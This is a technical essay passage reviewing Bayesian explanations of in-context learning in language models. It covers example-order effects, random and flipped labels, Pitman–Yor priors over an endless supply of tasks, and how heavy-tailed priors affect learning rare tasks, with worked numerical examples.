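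Much of the effect of example order comes from the numerical codes that mark each token's position in a transformer. When Chlon and colleagues reset these codes at the start of each example, the variation between orders in a Bayesian prediction task fell by a factor of 21. The same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats in a task where the first example had a special role. A model of ordinary text needs information about position, and the training loss does little to make it ignore that information in the rare prompts where order is irrelevant.

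The forecasts themselves were close to Bayesian. After 256 random binary digits, Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts were within 0.020 bits of the posterior predictive, although Chlon and colleagues first mixed in 1% of a uniform forecast. With that many digits, however, the observed frequency works about as well. After four digits, the model's order-averaged forecasts were 0.13 bits closer to the Bayesian ones than to raw frequencies. Raw frequencies are a weak baseline, because they give zero probability to any outcome that hasn't yet occurred. Adding one to each count before calculating the frequencies removed most of the difference, and that rule is the posterior predictive under a uniform prior.

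### A prior over ordered text

A model could also be sensitive to order because it has a prior over sources in which order matters. Suppose a reader thinks that each flip may depend on the one before, and puts uniform priors on the chance of a head after a head and the chance of a head after a tail. After three heads and then three tails, a tail has followed a tail twice and a head has never followed a tail, so the reader's forecast of a head is 1/4. After three repetitions of "heads, tails", the forecast is 3/4. Both sequences contain three heads and three tails, and a reader who assumed independent flips would forecast 1/2 after either.

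This reader's forecasts also depend on how far ahead the flip is. After the alternating sequence, the reader gives heads a probability of 0.75 on the next flip and 0.30 on the one after. A consistent Bayesian reader with a fixed prior can thus violate both order-indifference and the martingale property as Falck and colleagues define it. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) treats exchangeable sequences as the special case in which the source has no memory. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that Xie and colleagues' theory doesn't assume exchangeable examples either, but argue that its other assumptions make the predictions nearly the same.

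This reply is mathematically correct, but it could explain almost any behaviour unless someone states the prior and tests it. The prompts in the coin experiment also said that the flips were independent, and a reader who believed this would ignore their order. However, a model of web text should predict the results that writers report after such a sentence, rather than how coins actually fall.

Gupta and colleagues tested a more specific alternative, in which old evidence gradually loses its influence. Their forecast of a head is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and each flip changes the two counts by

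$$\alpha\leftarrow\gamma\alpha+[\text{head}],\qquad \beta\leftarrow\gamma\beta+[\text{tail}],$$

where a bracket is 1 if that result occurred and 0 otherwise. If $\gamma=1$, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. If $\gamma$ is smaller, the total weight of the evidence never exceeds about $1/(1-\gamma)$ flips. The best fit for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.88, or roughly eight flips, and for its instruction-tuned version 0.47, or about two. For Mistral-7B, instruction tuning had the opposite effect and raised $\gamma$ from 0.69 to 0.91. But the coin in this test changed from 75% heads to 25% after 50 flips, so it was sensible to discount old evidence. The fits show that the models adapt to change, and cannot tell us whether they would also forget the early flips of a steady coin.

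Hidden Markov sources, whose states are unseen, are a harder test. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, gave pretrained Qwen and Llama models sequences of up to 2,048 symbols from 234 such sources, each with between 2 and 64 hidden states. They compared the models' predictions with those of an algorithm given each source's true parameters. The models' accuracy approached the algorithm's when the sources were fairly predictable and the influence of past states faded quickly. The models also did better than Baum–Welch, the standard method for fitting such a source, even though Baum–Welch was given the number of states.

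These artificial sources are very unlikely to appear in web text, so the models could not have succeeded by picking one from a memorized list. But the case that they infer hidden states is weaker when the influence of past states fades quickly, because the latest symbol alone then supports predictions almost as good as those from the whole history. The result also doesn't identify a prior, because the prior hardly matters with thousands of symbols in the prompt.

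### Do learning curves reveal a prior?

The first few examples in a prompt are more revealing, and the rate at which a model improves with each of them might expose its prior. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive a formula for this curve. In the simplest version, the intended task has prior probability $\rho^+$ and gives each example a probability of $P^+$, while all other tasks together have $\rho^-$ and $P^-$. After $n$ examples, the probability of the next correct example is

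$$\frac{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn+1}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn}},$$

where $K$ measures how much the model learns from each example. If $\rho^+=0.01$, $P^+=0.8$, $P^-=0.2$ and $K=1$, the probability is 0.21 with no examples, 0.44 with three and 0.75 with five. A rarer task produces a curve of the same shape that rises later.

Arora and colleagues fitted the formula to small transformers trained on GINC, Xie and colleagues' artificial corpus, in which all five concepts are equally common. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, consistent with the corpus. Arora and colleagues also used only the first 5% of each curve to predict the rest. The Bayesian formula's average error was 4.9% of the mean probability, compared with 6.2% for a power law, the best of three alternatives.

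The Bayesian formula's advantage disappeared on seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Its average error was 16.3%, compared with 16.0% to 16.8% for the alternatives, which involve no prior. Arora and colleagues say that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it. The fitted values of $\rho^+$ for these models are therefore hard to interpret as real priors over tasks.

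### Random and flipped labels

Researchers have also changed the labels in few-shot prompts to test whether examples select a familiar task or teach a new one (the retrieval and learning modes of the mixture theory). In 2022, Min and colleagues reported that replacing the correct labels with random ones barely reduced accuracy, which suggested that examples mostly indicate the format and kind of task. In 2023, Kossen and colleagues found that the labels do matter, but that examples cannot fully overcome associations the model learned in pretraining.

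A Bayesian reader could take every label into account and still produce the result with random labels. Suppose the reader considers two tasks, ordinary sentiment classification and a version with the labels swapped, and expects 70% of labels to follow whichever task applies. Each correct label then favours the ordinary task by 7 to 3, and each wrong one favours the swapped task by the same ratio. Four correct and four wrong labels cancel out, leaving the ordinary task as likely as before. The experiment therefore can't distinguish this reader from a model that ignores labels.

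Consistently flipped labels are more informative. Eight of them multiply the odds of the swapped task by $(7/3)^8$, or about 880. If the ordinary task was 1,000 times as likely beforehand, the reader now considers the two tasks almost equally likely. A reader who expected labels to be 95% reliable, rather than 70%, would favour the swapped task after three examples.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) ran this test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight flipped examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the flipped labels on 52–53% of movie reviews. Krishna Kumar concludes that examples cannot redefine what labels mean, but the main measure behind this conclusion counts answers that are both correct and flipped, which is impossible by definition. The shift towards the flipped labels is more informative, as accuracy on the ordinary task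 fell by 5–10 points with one flipped example and by more than 40 with eight.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested learned flipped tasks in context, including some without attention. The two papers' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Before seeing any examples, Llama would have matched the flipped labels on about 10% of one set of reviews, so reaching 53% is a substantial improvement but still far from mastering the new task.

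The results with four news topics don't fit well with a model that is only uncertain whether the task uses the ordinary or the rearranged labels. After eight examples with rearranged labels, Llama gave the ordinary label 44% of the time and the rearranged label 21%. The other 35% of its answers fit neither task, and a model uncertain only between those two tasks would rarely give such answers.

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, replicated the random-label result on six newer base models (without instruction tuning) with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. Liu then gave all eight examples in the prompt the same label. When every example was a description of a cat labelled "cat", the models correctly labelled descriptions of dogs at most 12% of the time, compared with 51–86% when the examples used both labels. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and zero when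 all eight were.

When the labels were nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", the models gave 42–67% of the probability to the words in the prompt and less than 0.2% to "dog". Liu argues that this contradicts Bayesian accounts, because a Bayesian reader should learn nothing from varied nonsense. But if the prior includes tasks whose answers are arbitrary codes, eight nonsense labels are strong evidence for such a task and against "dog". The result still counts against the narrower view that examples only select among tasks with familiar labels.

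When all the labels were "cat", Liu could also read the correct answer from the activations in Llama-3.2-1B's middle layers almost every time, but later layers replaced it with the label from the prompt. The model had evidently identified the dog, so it failed at selecting which answer the prompt called for.

None of these experiments includes the largest current models, and size probably matters. Krishna Kumar cites 2023 work by Wei and colleagues in which models the size of GPT-3 could eventually adopt flipped labels but smaller models could not.

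### Corpus, network or prompt format?

Most of this evidence is about trained networks. GINC is the only case where researchers could compare a model's apparent prior with the known distribution of tasks in its corpus. The bias towards heads that Gupta and colleagues found may well come from web text. Some models' vocabularies have no single token for "tails", but this is only indirect evidence.

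Other results depend on the format of the prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, identical labels reduced accuracy by only 18 percentage points when Liu used the model's chat format, compared with 52 to 87 points for instruction-tuned models given plain text. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven instruction-tuned models 100 coin flips, either together in one prompt or one at a time in a conversation. The smaller models' forecasts for the same flips differed visibly between the two formats.

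In the conversations, smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 100%. For the larger models, the wording of the question is a more likely explanation than a bad prior, because after 100 flips most priors would lead to forecasts close to the observed frequency. Samanta and colleagues asked the models to predict the next flip, and if 75% of flips are heads, the best single answer is always "heads". A model trained to give correct answers might therefore put nearly all its probability on heads even if it had estimated the bias accurately.

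A separate experiment with film ratings avoids some of this ambiguity because models were asked directly for the hidden variable, which was the user's type. Larger models were better at inferring which of four types a user belonged to, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of the user's next rating. A Bayesian predictor would use the same probabilities over types for both answers.

A model whose predictions change with the format could still have a prior. A chat and a plain list of flips come from different kinds of document, so a Bayesian predictor could treat the format as evidence. Its prior would then have to cover kinds of document as well as coin biases, and experiments that vary only the flips cannot reveal such a prior.

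## Can a prior allow for an endless supply of new tasks?

A Gaussian prior over regression weights generates a new task every time, because two draws from a continuous distribution almost never coincide. A prior over a finite list of $M$ tasks repeats them constantly, and generates nothing new once all $M$ have appeared. Web text appears to both repeat tasks and keep supplying new ones. Recipes and translations recur in many documents, yet someone who had read a billion pages would probably still find unfamiliar kinds of page.

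Statisticians have priors with this property. They call a Bayesian prior *nonparametric* if the number of components it uses grows with the data instead of being set in advance. The best-known examples are the *Dirichlet process* and a generalization of it, the *Pitman–Yor process*, which takes its name from a 1997 paper by Jim Pitman and Marc Yor.

### The seating rule

Both processes follow from a simple rule for predicting the next task. Suppose that a reader has seen $n$ documents, which used $K$ different tasks, and that task $k$ accounts for $N_k$ of them. For the next document,

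$$P(\text{new task})=\frac{\theta+dK}{\theta+n},\qquad P(\text{task }k)=\frac{N_k-d}{\theta+n}.$$

The concentration $\theta$ sets how readily new tasks appear at the start. The discount $d$ is at least 0 and less than 1, and $d=0$ gives the Dirichlet process. Textbooks call this way of assigning documents to tasks the Chinese restaurant process, since documents are like customers who either join an occupied table (a task) or start a new one. Each new task is drawn from a *base distribution*, such as a Gaussian over regression weights.

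Suppose ten documents have used three tasks, with six, three and one documents each, and let $\theta=1$. If $d=0$, the three tasks have probabilities of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.09, which leaves 0.09 for a new task. If $d=0.5$, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.23 and 0.05, which leaves 0.23 for a new task. The discount removes half a document from every task, which halves the probability of the task seen once but barely lowers that of the most common task. New tasks also make further new tasks more likely, because $K$ appears in the numerator.

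This feedback has a large effect on growth. Each document multiplies the expected value of $\theta+dK$ by $1+d/(\theta+n)$, and the product of these factors grows like $n^d$. Without a discount there is no feedback, and the expected number of tasks is the sum of $\theta/(\theta+i)$ over the documents so far, which grows only like $\theta\log n$. With $\theta=10$, the expected values are:

| Documents seen | Tasks, $d=0$ | Next task is new | Tasks, $d=0.5$ | Next task is new |
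|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 9.1% | 47 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 70 | 0.10% | 621 | 3.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 116 | 0.001% | 6,384 | 0.32% |

Going from a million documents to 100 million would add about 46 tasks in the first case and 58,000 in the second.

The seating rule gives a sequence of tasks the same probability whatever order the documents come in. For example, with two tasks A and B, the sequences A, A, B and A, B, A both have probability $\frac{(1-d)(\theta+d)}{(\theta+1)(\theta+2)}$. Because the sequence is exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem implies that the tasks are drawn from an infinitely long list with fixed but unequal frequencies, which the reader gradually discovers. When $d$ is positive, the frequency of the $k$-th most common task falls off roughly as $k^{-1/d}$ far down the list. If $d=0.5$, a rare task twice as far down the list as another is about a quarter as common.

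A "new" task is therefore new only to the reader, because it was on the list from the start. Its content must also come from the base distribution. For example, if that distribution contains only coin-flipping tasks, no new task will ever be a translation task.

### Old and new tasks in one predictor

In regression, this prior combines the finite-list predictor with ridge regression. Suppose the reader knows the regression weight used in each of 198 documents, and that 99 used a weight of 0 and 99 used a weight of 3. Let $\theta=2$ and $d=0$, and let the base distribution be a standard Gaussian. The next document then has a 1% chance of using a new weight.

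With the earlier prompt of four examples with $x=1$, labels averaging 2 and a noise variance of 1, the reader is still almost sure that the weight is 3, and the estimate is 2.97. After 40 examples with the same average, a new weight is more than 200,000 times as likely as an old one, and the estimate falls to 1.95. If the reader had believed that 0 and 3 were the only possible weights, the estimate would have kept moving closer to 3.

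Raventós and colleagues produced a similar change in their networks by training them on a longer list of tasks, whereas here the evidence in a single prompt can cause it.

### Sharing tasks between sources

Each website could have its own Pitman–Yor process, with different tasks being common on different sites. But if the base distribution were continuous, no two sites would ever share a task. A *hierarchical* process solves this by drawing the base distribution from another Pitman–Yor process, which gives all the sites a common stock of tasks with definite frequencies. Each site's new tasks come from this stock, so they are often tasks that already appear on other sites.

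This idea became established in language modelling long before in-context learning. In 2006, Yee Whye Teh proposed a hierarchical Pitman–Yor model that predicts a word from the few words before it. Each context has its own process, and the base distribution for a long context is the distribution for a shorter one. Suppose that "umbrella" has preceded "stand" three times and "shop" once, with $\theta=1$ and $d=0.5$. If each of these two words came from the shorter context only once, the model gives that context a weight of

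$$\frac{1+0.5\times2}{1+4}=0.4.$$

A word that has never followed "umbrella" but has a probability of 0.1% in the shorter context therefore gets a probability of 0.04%. Teh showed that Kneser–Ney smoothing, then a leading method for handling rare word sequences, approximates inference in this model.

In the two-stage models of Goldwater, Griffiths and Johnson (2011), a generator proposes words and a second process, such as Pitman–Yor, determines how often each one recurs. The second stage can produce power-law word frequencies even if the generator doesn't. A similar prior over tasks would model which tasks are possible separately from how often writers return to each.

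### Two power laws

A single Pitman–Yor process may still have the wrong shape. In *Beyond the Chinese Restaurant and Pitman-Yor processes*, Ayed, Lee and Caron (2019) studied word frequencies in four text collections and how often Twitter users mentioned others. In the largest text collection, of about 18 million words, the fitted power-law exponent was near 1 for common words and about 2.3 for rare ones. Doubling a word's rank therefore roughly halves its frequency among common words but divides it by about five among rare words.

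A Pitman–Yor process with positive $\theta$ follows a power law only at the rare end. With $\theta=0$ it can follow one at both ends, but only with the same exponent. Ayed and colleagues built two processes with a separate exponent for each end, then measured the discrepancy between data simulated from each fitted model and the real data. On the largest text collection, the discrepancy was 0.081 for Pitman–Yor and 0.033 and 0.034 for the other two. On the Twitter data, it was 0.26 for Pitman–Yor and 0.10 and 0.047 for the other two. However, one of the two new processes did worse than Pitman–Yor on a collection of machine learning papers.

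Ayed and colleagues stress that they compared how well the models fit and did not test whether the data really follow two power laws. Their data also describe words and Twitter users, not tasks. But if task frequencies had a similar shape, the common tasks that researchers can easily count would be a poor guide to the number of rare ones.

### Syntax and knowledge

*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a Pitman–Yor process to explain how language models learn from text. In its model of text, every sentence combines a piece of knowledge with a way of expressing it. "Alice was born on January 1, 2000" and "Alice entered the world on January 1, 2000" express the same knowledge through different syntax. Syntax is parametric, with a fixed number of patterns. Knowledge is a Pitman–Yor mixture whose components are clusters of related knowledge. To produce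 a sentence, the model draws a cluster, then a piece of knowledge from it, then a pattern suited to that knowledge.

The main theorem concerns the extra log loss of the best possible learner compared with a predictor that knows the true syntax and knowledge from the start. Averaged over $N$ sentences, this excess is at most of the order of

$$\frac{D_{\text{knw}}}{N^{1-d}}+\frac{n_s\,D_{\text{syn}}}{N},$$

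apart from logarithmic factors. Each knowledge cluster has $D_{\text{knw}}$ parameters, and each of the $n_s$ syntactic patterns has $D_{\text{syn}}$. If $d=0.5$, a hundred times as much text divides the syntax term by 100 but the knowledge term by only 10. A learner should therefore master syntax early and spend most of its training on knowledge, with common facts before rare ones.

The slow rate comes from the tail of the list. Suppose the learner concentrates on the $N^d$ most common clusters. Learning their parameters adds about $N^dD_{\text{knw}}$ to the total loss, or $D_{\text{knw}}/N^{1-d}$ per sentence. The other clusters have a total probability of about $N^{-(1-d)}$, so neglecting them adds a loss that shrinks at the same rate. The theorem gives only an upper bound, but Pan and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound in a simplified question-and-answer version, where every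 unseen cluster adds at least a fixed amount to the loss.

A second result limits the size of the model instead of the amount of data. Suppose the model can store $C$ bits about clusters whose frequencies follow a power law. The smallest possible excess loss is then proportional to $C^{1-1/d}$, so with $d=0.5$, doubling the capacity halves the excess loss. The best allocation gives bits to common clusters and none to clusters below a certain frequency, however many times those clusters appear in the training data.

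Pan and colleagues tested these predictions on invented biographies of 400,000 people, each with six attributes such as birth date and employer. Some people appeared much more often than others, according to a power law. Loss fell early in training for all the biographies, then fell further for people who appeared often, and only later for those who appeared rarely. A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave wrong answers about people who appeared fewer than 508 times, regardless of how often training repeated the data. When everyone appeared equally often, loss stayed nearly flat as models grew, then dropped suddenly once they reached a critical size.

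These experiments support the claims about power-law frequencies. They don't test the endless supply of new clusters, because the list of people was finite.

Pan and colleagues also trained models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The loss fell at rates similar to those on artificial data with frequency exponents between 1.35 and 1.5, which would put $d$ between 0.67 and 0.74. This estimate assumes that the loss falls slowly because of rare knowledge. Other features of text, such as hierarchical grammar, could have the same effect, so the estimate is weak evidence about the frequency of facts and even weaker evidence about tasks. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, smaller models failed on knowledge that was rare in the training text, while larger models could answer questions about rarer knowledge. This result agrees more directly with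 the predicted cutoff.

The paper leaves these pieces of knowledge abstract. A cluster fits the definition of a task in a narrow sense, since someone who reads "Alice was born on" has to infer which cluster the sentence comes from. But the model draws a cluster for each sentence independently, so clusters don't persist from one sentence to the next as a task must. Once a learner knows the true syntax and knowledge, earlier sentences in a prompt don't help it predict the next one, so there would be no in-context learning across sentences.

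We could fix this by treating each draw in the model as a whole document of examples that follow one rule, with $N$ counting documents. The bound on training loss should then still hold, and rare rules would take longer to learn than common ones. But we still would not know how quickly accuracy improves with the number of examples in a prompt.

### When the prompt reveals the prior

In the setups so far, the model learns during pretraining how common each task is, then uses those frequencies for every prompt. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) lets the prior vary between prompts. Each prompt starts with 20 datasets of 50 examples each. Every dataset has its own regression weights, all drawn from the same prior. The target dataset follows, with new weights from that prior.

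In one dimension, suppose the weights in the earlier datasets have mean 5 and variance 1, and the target has the usual four examples with $x=1$ and labels averaging 2. A reader who has learned the centre of the prior estimates the target weight as $(5+8)/(1+4)=2.6$, instead of the earlier 1.6. A reader who mistook all the examples for a single task would estimate almost 5, because the thousand earlier examples would far outweigh the four new ones.

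Zhu and colleagues trained a small transformer on eight-dimensional versions of this problem, in which the centre of the prior varied between $-8$ and 8. Its predictions closely matched those of a much slower sampling method given the correct form of the model and the same data. In a separate test on yes-or-no labels, the network's predictions were much closer to those based on the true prior than to those based on pooling all the examples. The earlier datasets helped most when the target had few examples. With 20 target examples, a network without the earlier datasets eventually did about as well.

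The network could also handle some priors outside its training range. In one experiment, the weights came from Student-t distributions, which produce extreme values more often than a Gaussian. A network trained only on a nearly Gaussian Student-t still worked with moderately heavier tails, but became less accurate when the tails were so heavy that the distribution had no mean. Training on a wide enough mixture of tails fixed this. The sampling method succeeded and failed on almost the same priors, so the limits seem to come mostly from the distribution over priors rather than the transformer.

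Results on real climate data were mixed. The network predicted air temperature from place, time and elevation, and the earlier datasets came from the same region at other times. When it was trained on all of 2019, adding two earlier datasets lowered the log loss on data from 2020 from −2.00 to −2.31. When it was trained on only the first half of the year and tested on the second half, adding them raised the mean squared error from 0.007 to 1.254. The network had learned how datasets from the first half of the year relate to one another, and applied that relationship to the second half, where it no longer held.

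This failure shows a general limit of hierarchical priors. A network that infers the prior from its prompt still needs a fixed distribution over possible priors, and that distribution can be wrong too. The experiments marked the start of every dataset with a special token, but web pages rarely mark so clearly where one task ends and another begins.

### Functions of unknown smoothness

"Nonparametric" has a second meaning in statistics, which concerns how complicated each task is. A straight line has two parameters, but an arbitrary curve needs infinitely many. Nonparametric regression estimates such curves, usually by assuming a certain degree of smoothness. Smoother curves are easier to estimate because nearby examples give more information about the value at a new point.

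Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, study pretraining on a mixture of several smoothness levels. The test function has smoothness $\beta$, which the model isn't told. They prove that a large enough transformer with enough pretraining data can achieve an error of at most the order of

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+p)}$$

after $n$ examples with $p$ inputs each. Even an estimator that knew the distribution of test functions could not achieve a faster rate. With one input, a hundred times as many examples divide this bound by about 22 if $\beta=1$ and by about 60 if $\beta=4$. The transformer gets both rates because it approximates the posterior mean, which gives more weight to whichever smoothness levels fit the examples.

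The theorem also allows some functions to be more common at test time than in pretraining. This shift multiplies only the part of the error that comes from imperfect pretraining, so a better-trained network is less sensitive to it. The test functions must come from the range that pretraining covered. The theorem gives no figure for how large the network must be, and it assumes that training finds the best weights for the pretraining data. In simulations with 30 examples and four smoothness levels, a 24-layer transformer's error fell with smoothness roughly as the theory predicts, even when the distribution of test functions shifted.

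A prior can be nonparametric in its number of tasks or in the number of parameters per task, and neither implies the other. A Pitman–Yor process over coins has infinitely many tasks with one parameter each. Ma and colleagues' prior has infinitely many parameters per task but only a few smoothness levels, and more data doesn't add to them. It can supply endless new functions, as a Gaussian prior can supply endless new weight vectors, but it has no mechanism for making particular functions recur. A prior for web text might need both properties, since a few parameters can hardly describe a task like writing in a given style.

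### What an endless list still assumes

An endless list removes the need to choose $M$. The number of tasks the reader has met depends on how much text it has seen, so the useful quantity is how fast that number grows. An endless list also gives new tasks a positive probability at every stage, whereas a reader with a finite list would rule them out after seeing every task on it. It can also keep the loss falling slowly for as long as data arrive. With a finite list, the excess loss would eventually shrink at the faster rate of $1/N$, once the reader had met even the rarest tasks many times.

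A list of a trillion tasks with power-law frequencies would look the same as an endless one on any real corpus, so the data can't show that the list is infinite. Estimating the growth rate also still requires defining a task. Sorting the same pages by website would probably give a different value of $d$ than sorting them by format.

The priors also assume that documents are exchangeable. Pan and colleagues motivate their model with the growth of human knowledge, such as the discovery of new species, but its frequencies are fixed before the first sentence, so the reader only learns more about a world that doesn't change. On the real web, a new format or topic can spread within days. With $\theta=10$ and $d=0.5$, however, a task that first appears after a million documents has only a one in two million chance of appearing in the next one. Under the seating rule, a task's late arrival is evidence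 that it is rare, even though the task may just be new.

The basic versions also treat tasks as unrelated, because the content of each new task is drawn independently from the base distribution. If the reader already knows that distribution, practice at translating French into English and English into German does not help with French into German. Botha (2014), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Morphologically Rich Languages*, raises the same objection to treating words as opaque symbols, since an English speaker who knows "king" can understand "unkingly" without having seen it before. Similarly, the German for "umbrella manufacturers' trade union" is a single word, *Regenschirmherstellergewerkschaft*, which a model of whole words would treat as new even if every part had appeared many times in its training data. Botha extended the hierarchical Pitman–Yor language model to build compound words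 from their parts, and this improved its predictions.

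## What does a long tail of rare tasks do to in-context learning?

A power-law prior such as a Pitman–Yor process has a *long tail*, meaning that very many rare tasks together make up a large part of the total probability. Rare tasks are harder because a reader needs more evidence in the prompt to infer them and because a model gets less practice at them during pretraining.

### The cost of a low prior

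Suppose a task has prior probability $p$, and each example favours it over all the other tasks combined by $g$ nats on average. After $n$ examples, its odds are about

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{gn},$$

so it becomes more likely than not once $n$ exceeds roughly $\log(1/p)/g$. At 0.5 nats per example, a one-in-a-thousand task needs about 14 examples and a one-in-a-billion task about 42. Making the task a million times rarer adds only 28 examples, and both prompts are of ordinary few-shot length.

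As in Xie and colleagues' theory, similarity between tasks matters more. If each example provided only 0.05 nats of evidence, the two prompts would need 139 and 415 examples. An instruction can replace many examples. If a request for a Welsh translation is a million times as likely when the task is Welsh translation as when it isn't, the request alone provides 13.8 nats, about as much as 28 examples at 0.5 nats each.

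Rarity is a much bigger problem in pretraining. In a billion documents, a one-in-a-thousand task appears about a million times and a one-in-a-billion task about once. The logarithmic penalty for rarity is a best case, because the formula assumes that the model already knows how common the task is and what it predicts, and a model that has seen one instance probably knows neither.

### Heavy tails in theory

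Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, analyse both problems. Each task is a vector $\theta$, as in regression, drawn from a prior with density $\pi(\theta)$. The density of a heavy-tailed prior falls slowly far from the centre, so the rare tasks are those with unusually large parameters, not those low on a list ranked by frequency.

They measure how heavy the tail is by the largest whole number $q\ge2$ for which the average of $\|\theta\|^q$ is finite, so a smaller $q$ means a heavier tail. A Student-t distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom has finite moments only below order $\nu$, so $\nu=3$ gives $q=2$ and $\nu=10$ gives $q=9$. The usual Gaussian prior has finite moments of every order.

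Their first theorem concerns a model trained on $N$ tasks with $T$ observations each. It bounds the *generalization gap*, the difference between the model's expected loss on new tasks from the same prior and its training loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most of the order of

$$\frac{L_T\sqrt T}{\delta^{1/q}\sqrt N}\,\big(1+A_T\sqrt T+B_T T\big)\qquad\text{when }\delta<Ne^{-q}.$$

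Here $A_T$ measures how much the task affects the observations, $B_T$ how much earlier observations affect later ones, and $L_T$ how much the model's predictions change on average when one observation changes. For larger $\delta$, the factor $(\log 1/\delta)^{3/2}$ replaces $\delta^{-1/q}$.

With 1,000 tasks and a guarantee that holds 99.9% of the time, the factor $\delta^{-1/q}$ is about 32 for $q=2$ and 2.2 for $q=9$. Because the bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$, making up this difference would take more than 200 times as many tasks. This estimate is rough because it ignores the bound's other constants, which also depend on $q$. The penalty arises because a heavy-tailed prior occasionally produces extreme tasks, which a small sample of tasks represents badly.

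The second theorem assumes a Bayes-optimal predictor and asks how quickly the posterior settles on the true task $\theta^*$. For any fixed $\rho$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb E\big[D_\rho(\theta\,\|\,\theta^*)\big]\le\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\log\big(1/\pi(\theta^*)\big)}{T}+O\!\left(\frac{\log T}{T}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is a draw from the posterior and $D_\rho$, the Rényi divergence per observation, measures how much its predictions differ from those of the true task. The main term is the continuous counterpart of the $\log(1/p)$ cost. These are its values in nats for a single regression weight under two priors with mean 0 and variance 1:

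| True weight | Gaussian | Student-t, $\nu=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 9.7 |

Since $\pi$ is a density, each value depends on the units of $\theta$, so only the differences between the columns are meaningful. The Gaussian penalty is slightly lower for a weight of 1 but far higher for a weight of 10, because it grows with the square of the weight, while the Student-t penalty grows with the logarithm. In the earlier four-example case, the posterior mean for a true weight of 10 would be about 9.9 under the Student-t prior, compared with 8 for ridge regression.

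Together, the theorems imply that a heavy-tailed prior makes unusual tasks easier to infer from a prompt, but that the model needs more pretraining tasks to learn such a prior.

### Three numerical experiments

Azizian and Hasan tested these predictions on small GPT-2-style transformers. In the first two experiments, they drew the pretraining tasks from Student-t distributions with $\nu$ equal to 3, 5 or 10, from a Gaussian, or from a *generalized normal* family, whose density falls as $\exp(-|\theta/a|^\beta)$ with $\beta$ between 1 and 2.5. All of these distributions had mean 0 and variance 1 in each direction. They drew the test tasks from a Gaussian and moved its mean progressively further from zero.

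The first experiment used linear regression in eight dimensions, with label noise of variance 0.25 and up to 64 examples. When every training step used new tasks, lighter-tailed priors gave the lowest error for small shifts and heavier-tailed priors gave the lowest error for large shifts. With a small, fixed set of pretraining tasks, heavy-tailed priors lost their advantage on distant tasks. Changing $\beta$ in the generalized normal family had only a modest effect.

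In the second experiment, the networks predicted the next step of an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which a value drifts back towards a mean while random noise disturbs it. The process had eight dimensions, and prompts had up to 32 steps. The task set the mean and the speed of return, which was always between 0.3 and 0.5. In both families of priors, heavier tails again helped with large shifts and did little harm when there was no shift.

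The third experiment tested how dependence between observations, rather than tails, affects in-context learning. In a stochastic Volterra process, the influence of past values on the present fades as a power of elapsed time. Cutting the number of pretraining tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error on unshifted tasks when the exponent was 1, which gives the longest memory, but barely changed it when the exponent was 2. This agrees with the role of $B_T$ in the first theorem.

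The regression results support the practical advice more than the proposed mechanism. Ridge regression is the Bayes-optimal predictor for the Gaussian prior, and its error stayed constant as the shift grew. We should expect this with 64 examples, because even if all eight weights were 5, the prior would add only about 0.005 to the expected squared error, compared with about 0.04 from label noise. If the Gaussian-trained transformer had matched ridge regression, it would have handled these shifts almost perfectly. The advantage of heavy tails therefore probably came mainly from training on extreme tasks, not from a smaller $\log(1/\pi)$.

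Azizian and Hasan acknowledge that their evidence for the mechanism is indirect because they measured prediction error rather than the posterior itself. They also list the assumption of light-tailed noise and the lack of experiments on natural language as limits. The first theorem requires a loss that grows at most linearly with the error, but the experiments used squared error.

### Rare classes of images

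The idea that rare items encourage in-context learning comes from an earlier paper, *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022), which trained 12-layer transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight labeled images and a ninth whose label the network had to predict. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth image's class had already appeared three times. Each class kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorize the labels or copy the right one from the context.

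Two tests separated these strategies. One used new characters with randomly assigned labels, so only the context could help. The other used familiar characters that did not appear in the context, so only memory could help. In-context learning became stronger with more bursty sequences and with more classes, from 100 to 12,800. It also improved when images within a class varied more, because this made memorization harder.

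All classes were equally common in those runs. Chan and colleagues then made the frequency of the $k$-th most common class proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, a *Zipf distribution*. Raising $\alpha$ weakened in-context learning and strengthened memory for common classes. At $\alpha=1$, roughly the value for words in natural languages, the networks did well at both.

In this work, having a great many rare classes helped in-context learning, but a larger Zipf exponent reduces those classes' share of draws. With 12,800 classes, the ten most common make up 29% of draws at $\alpha=1$ and 94% at $\alpha=2$. Azizian and Hasan therefore summarize the work loosely when they cite it as evidence that heavier tails help up to a point.

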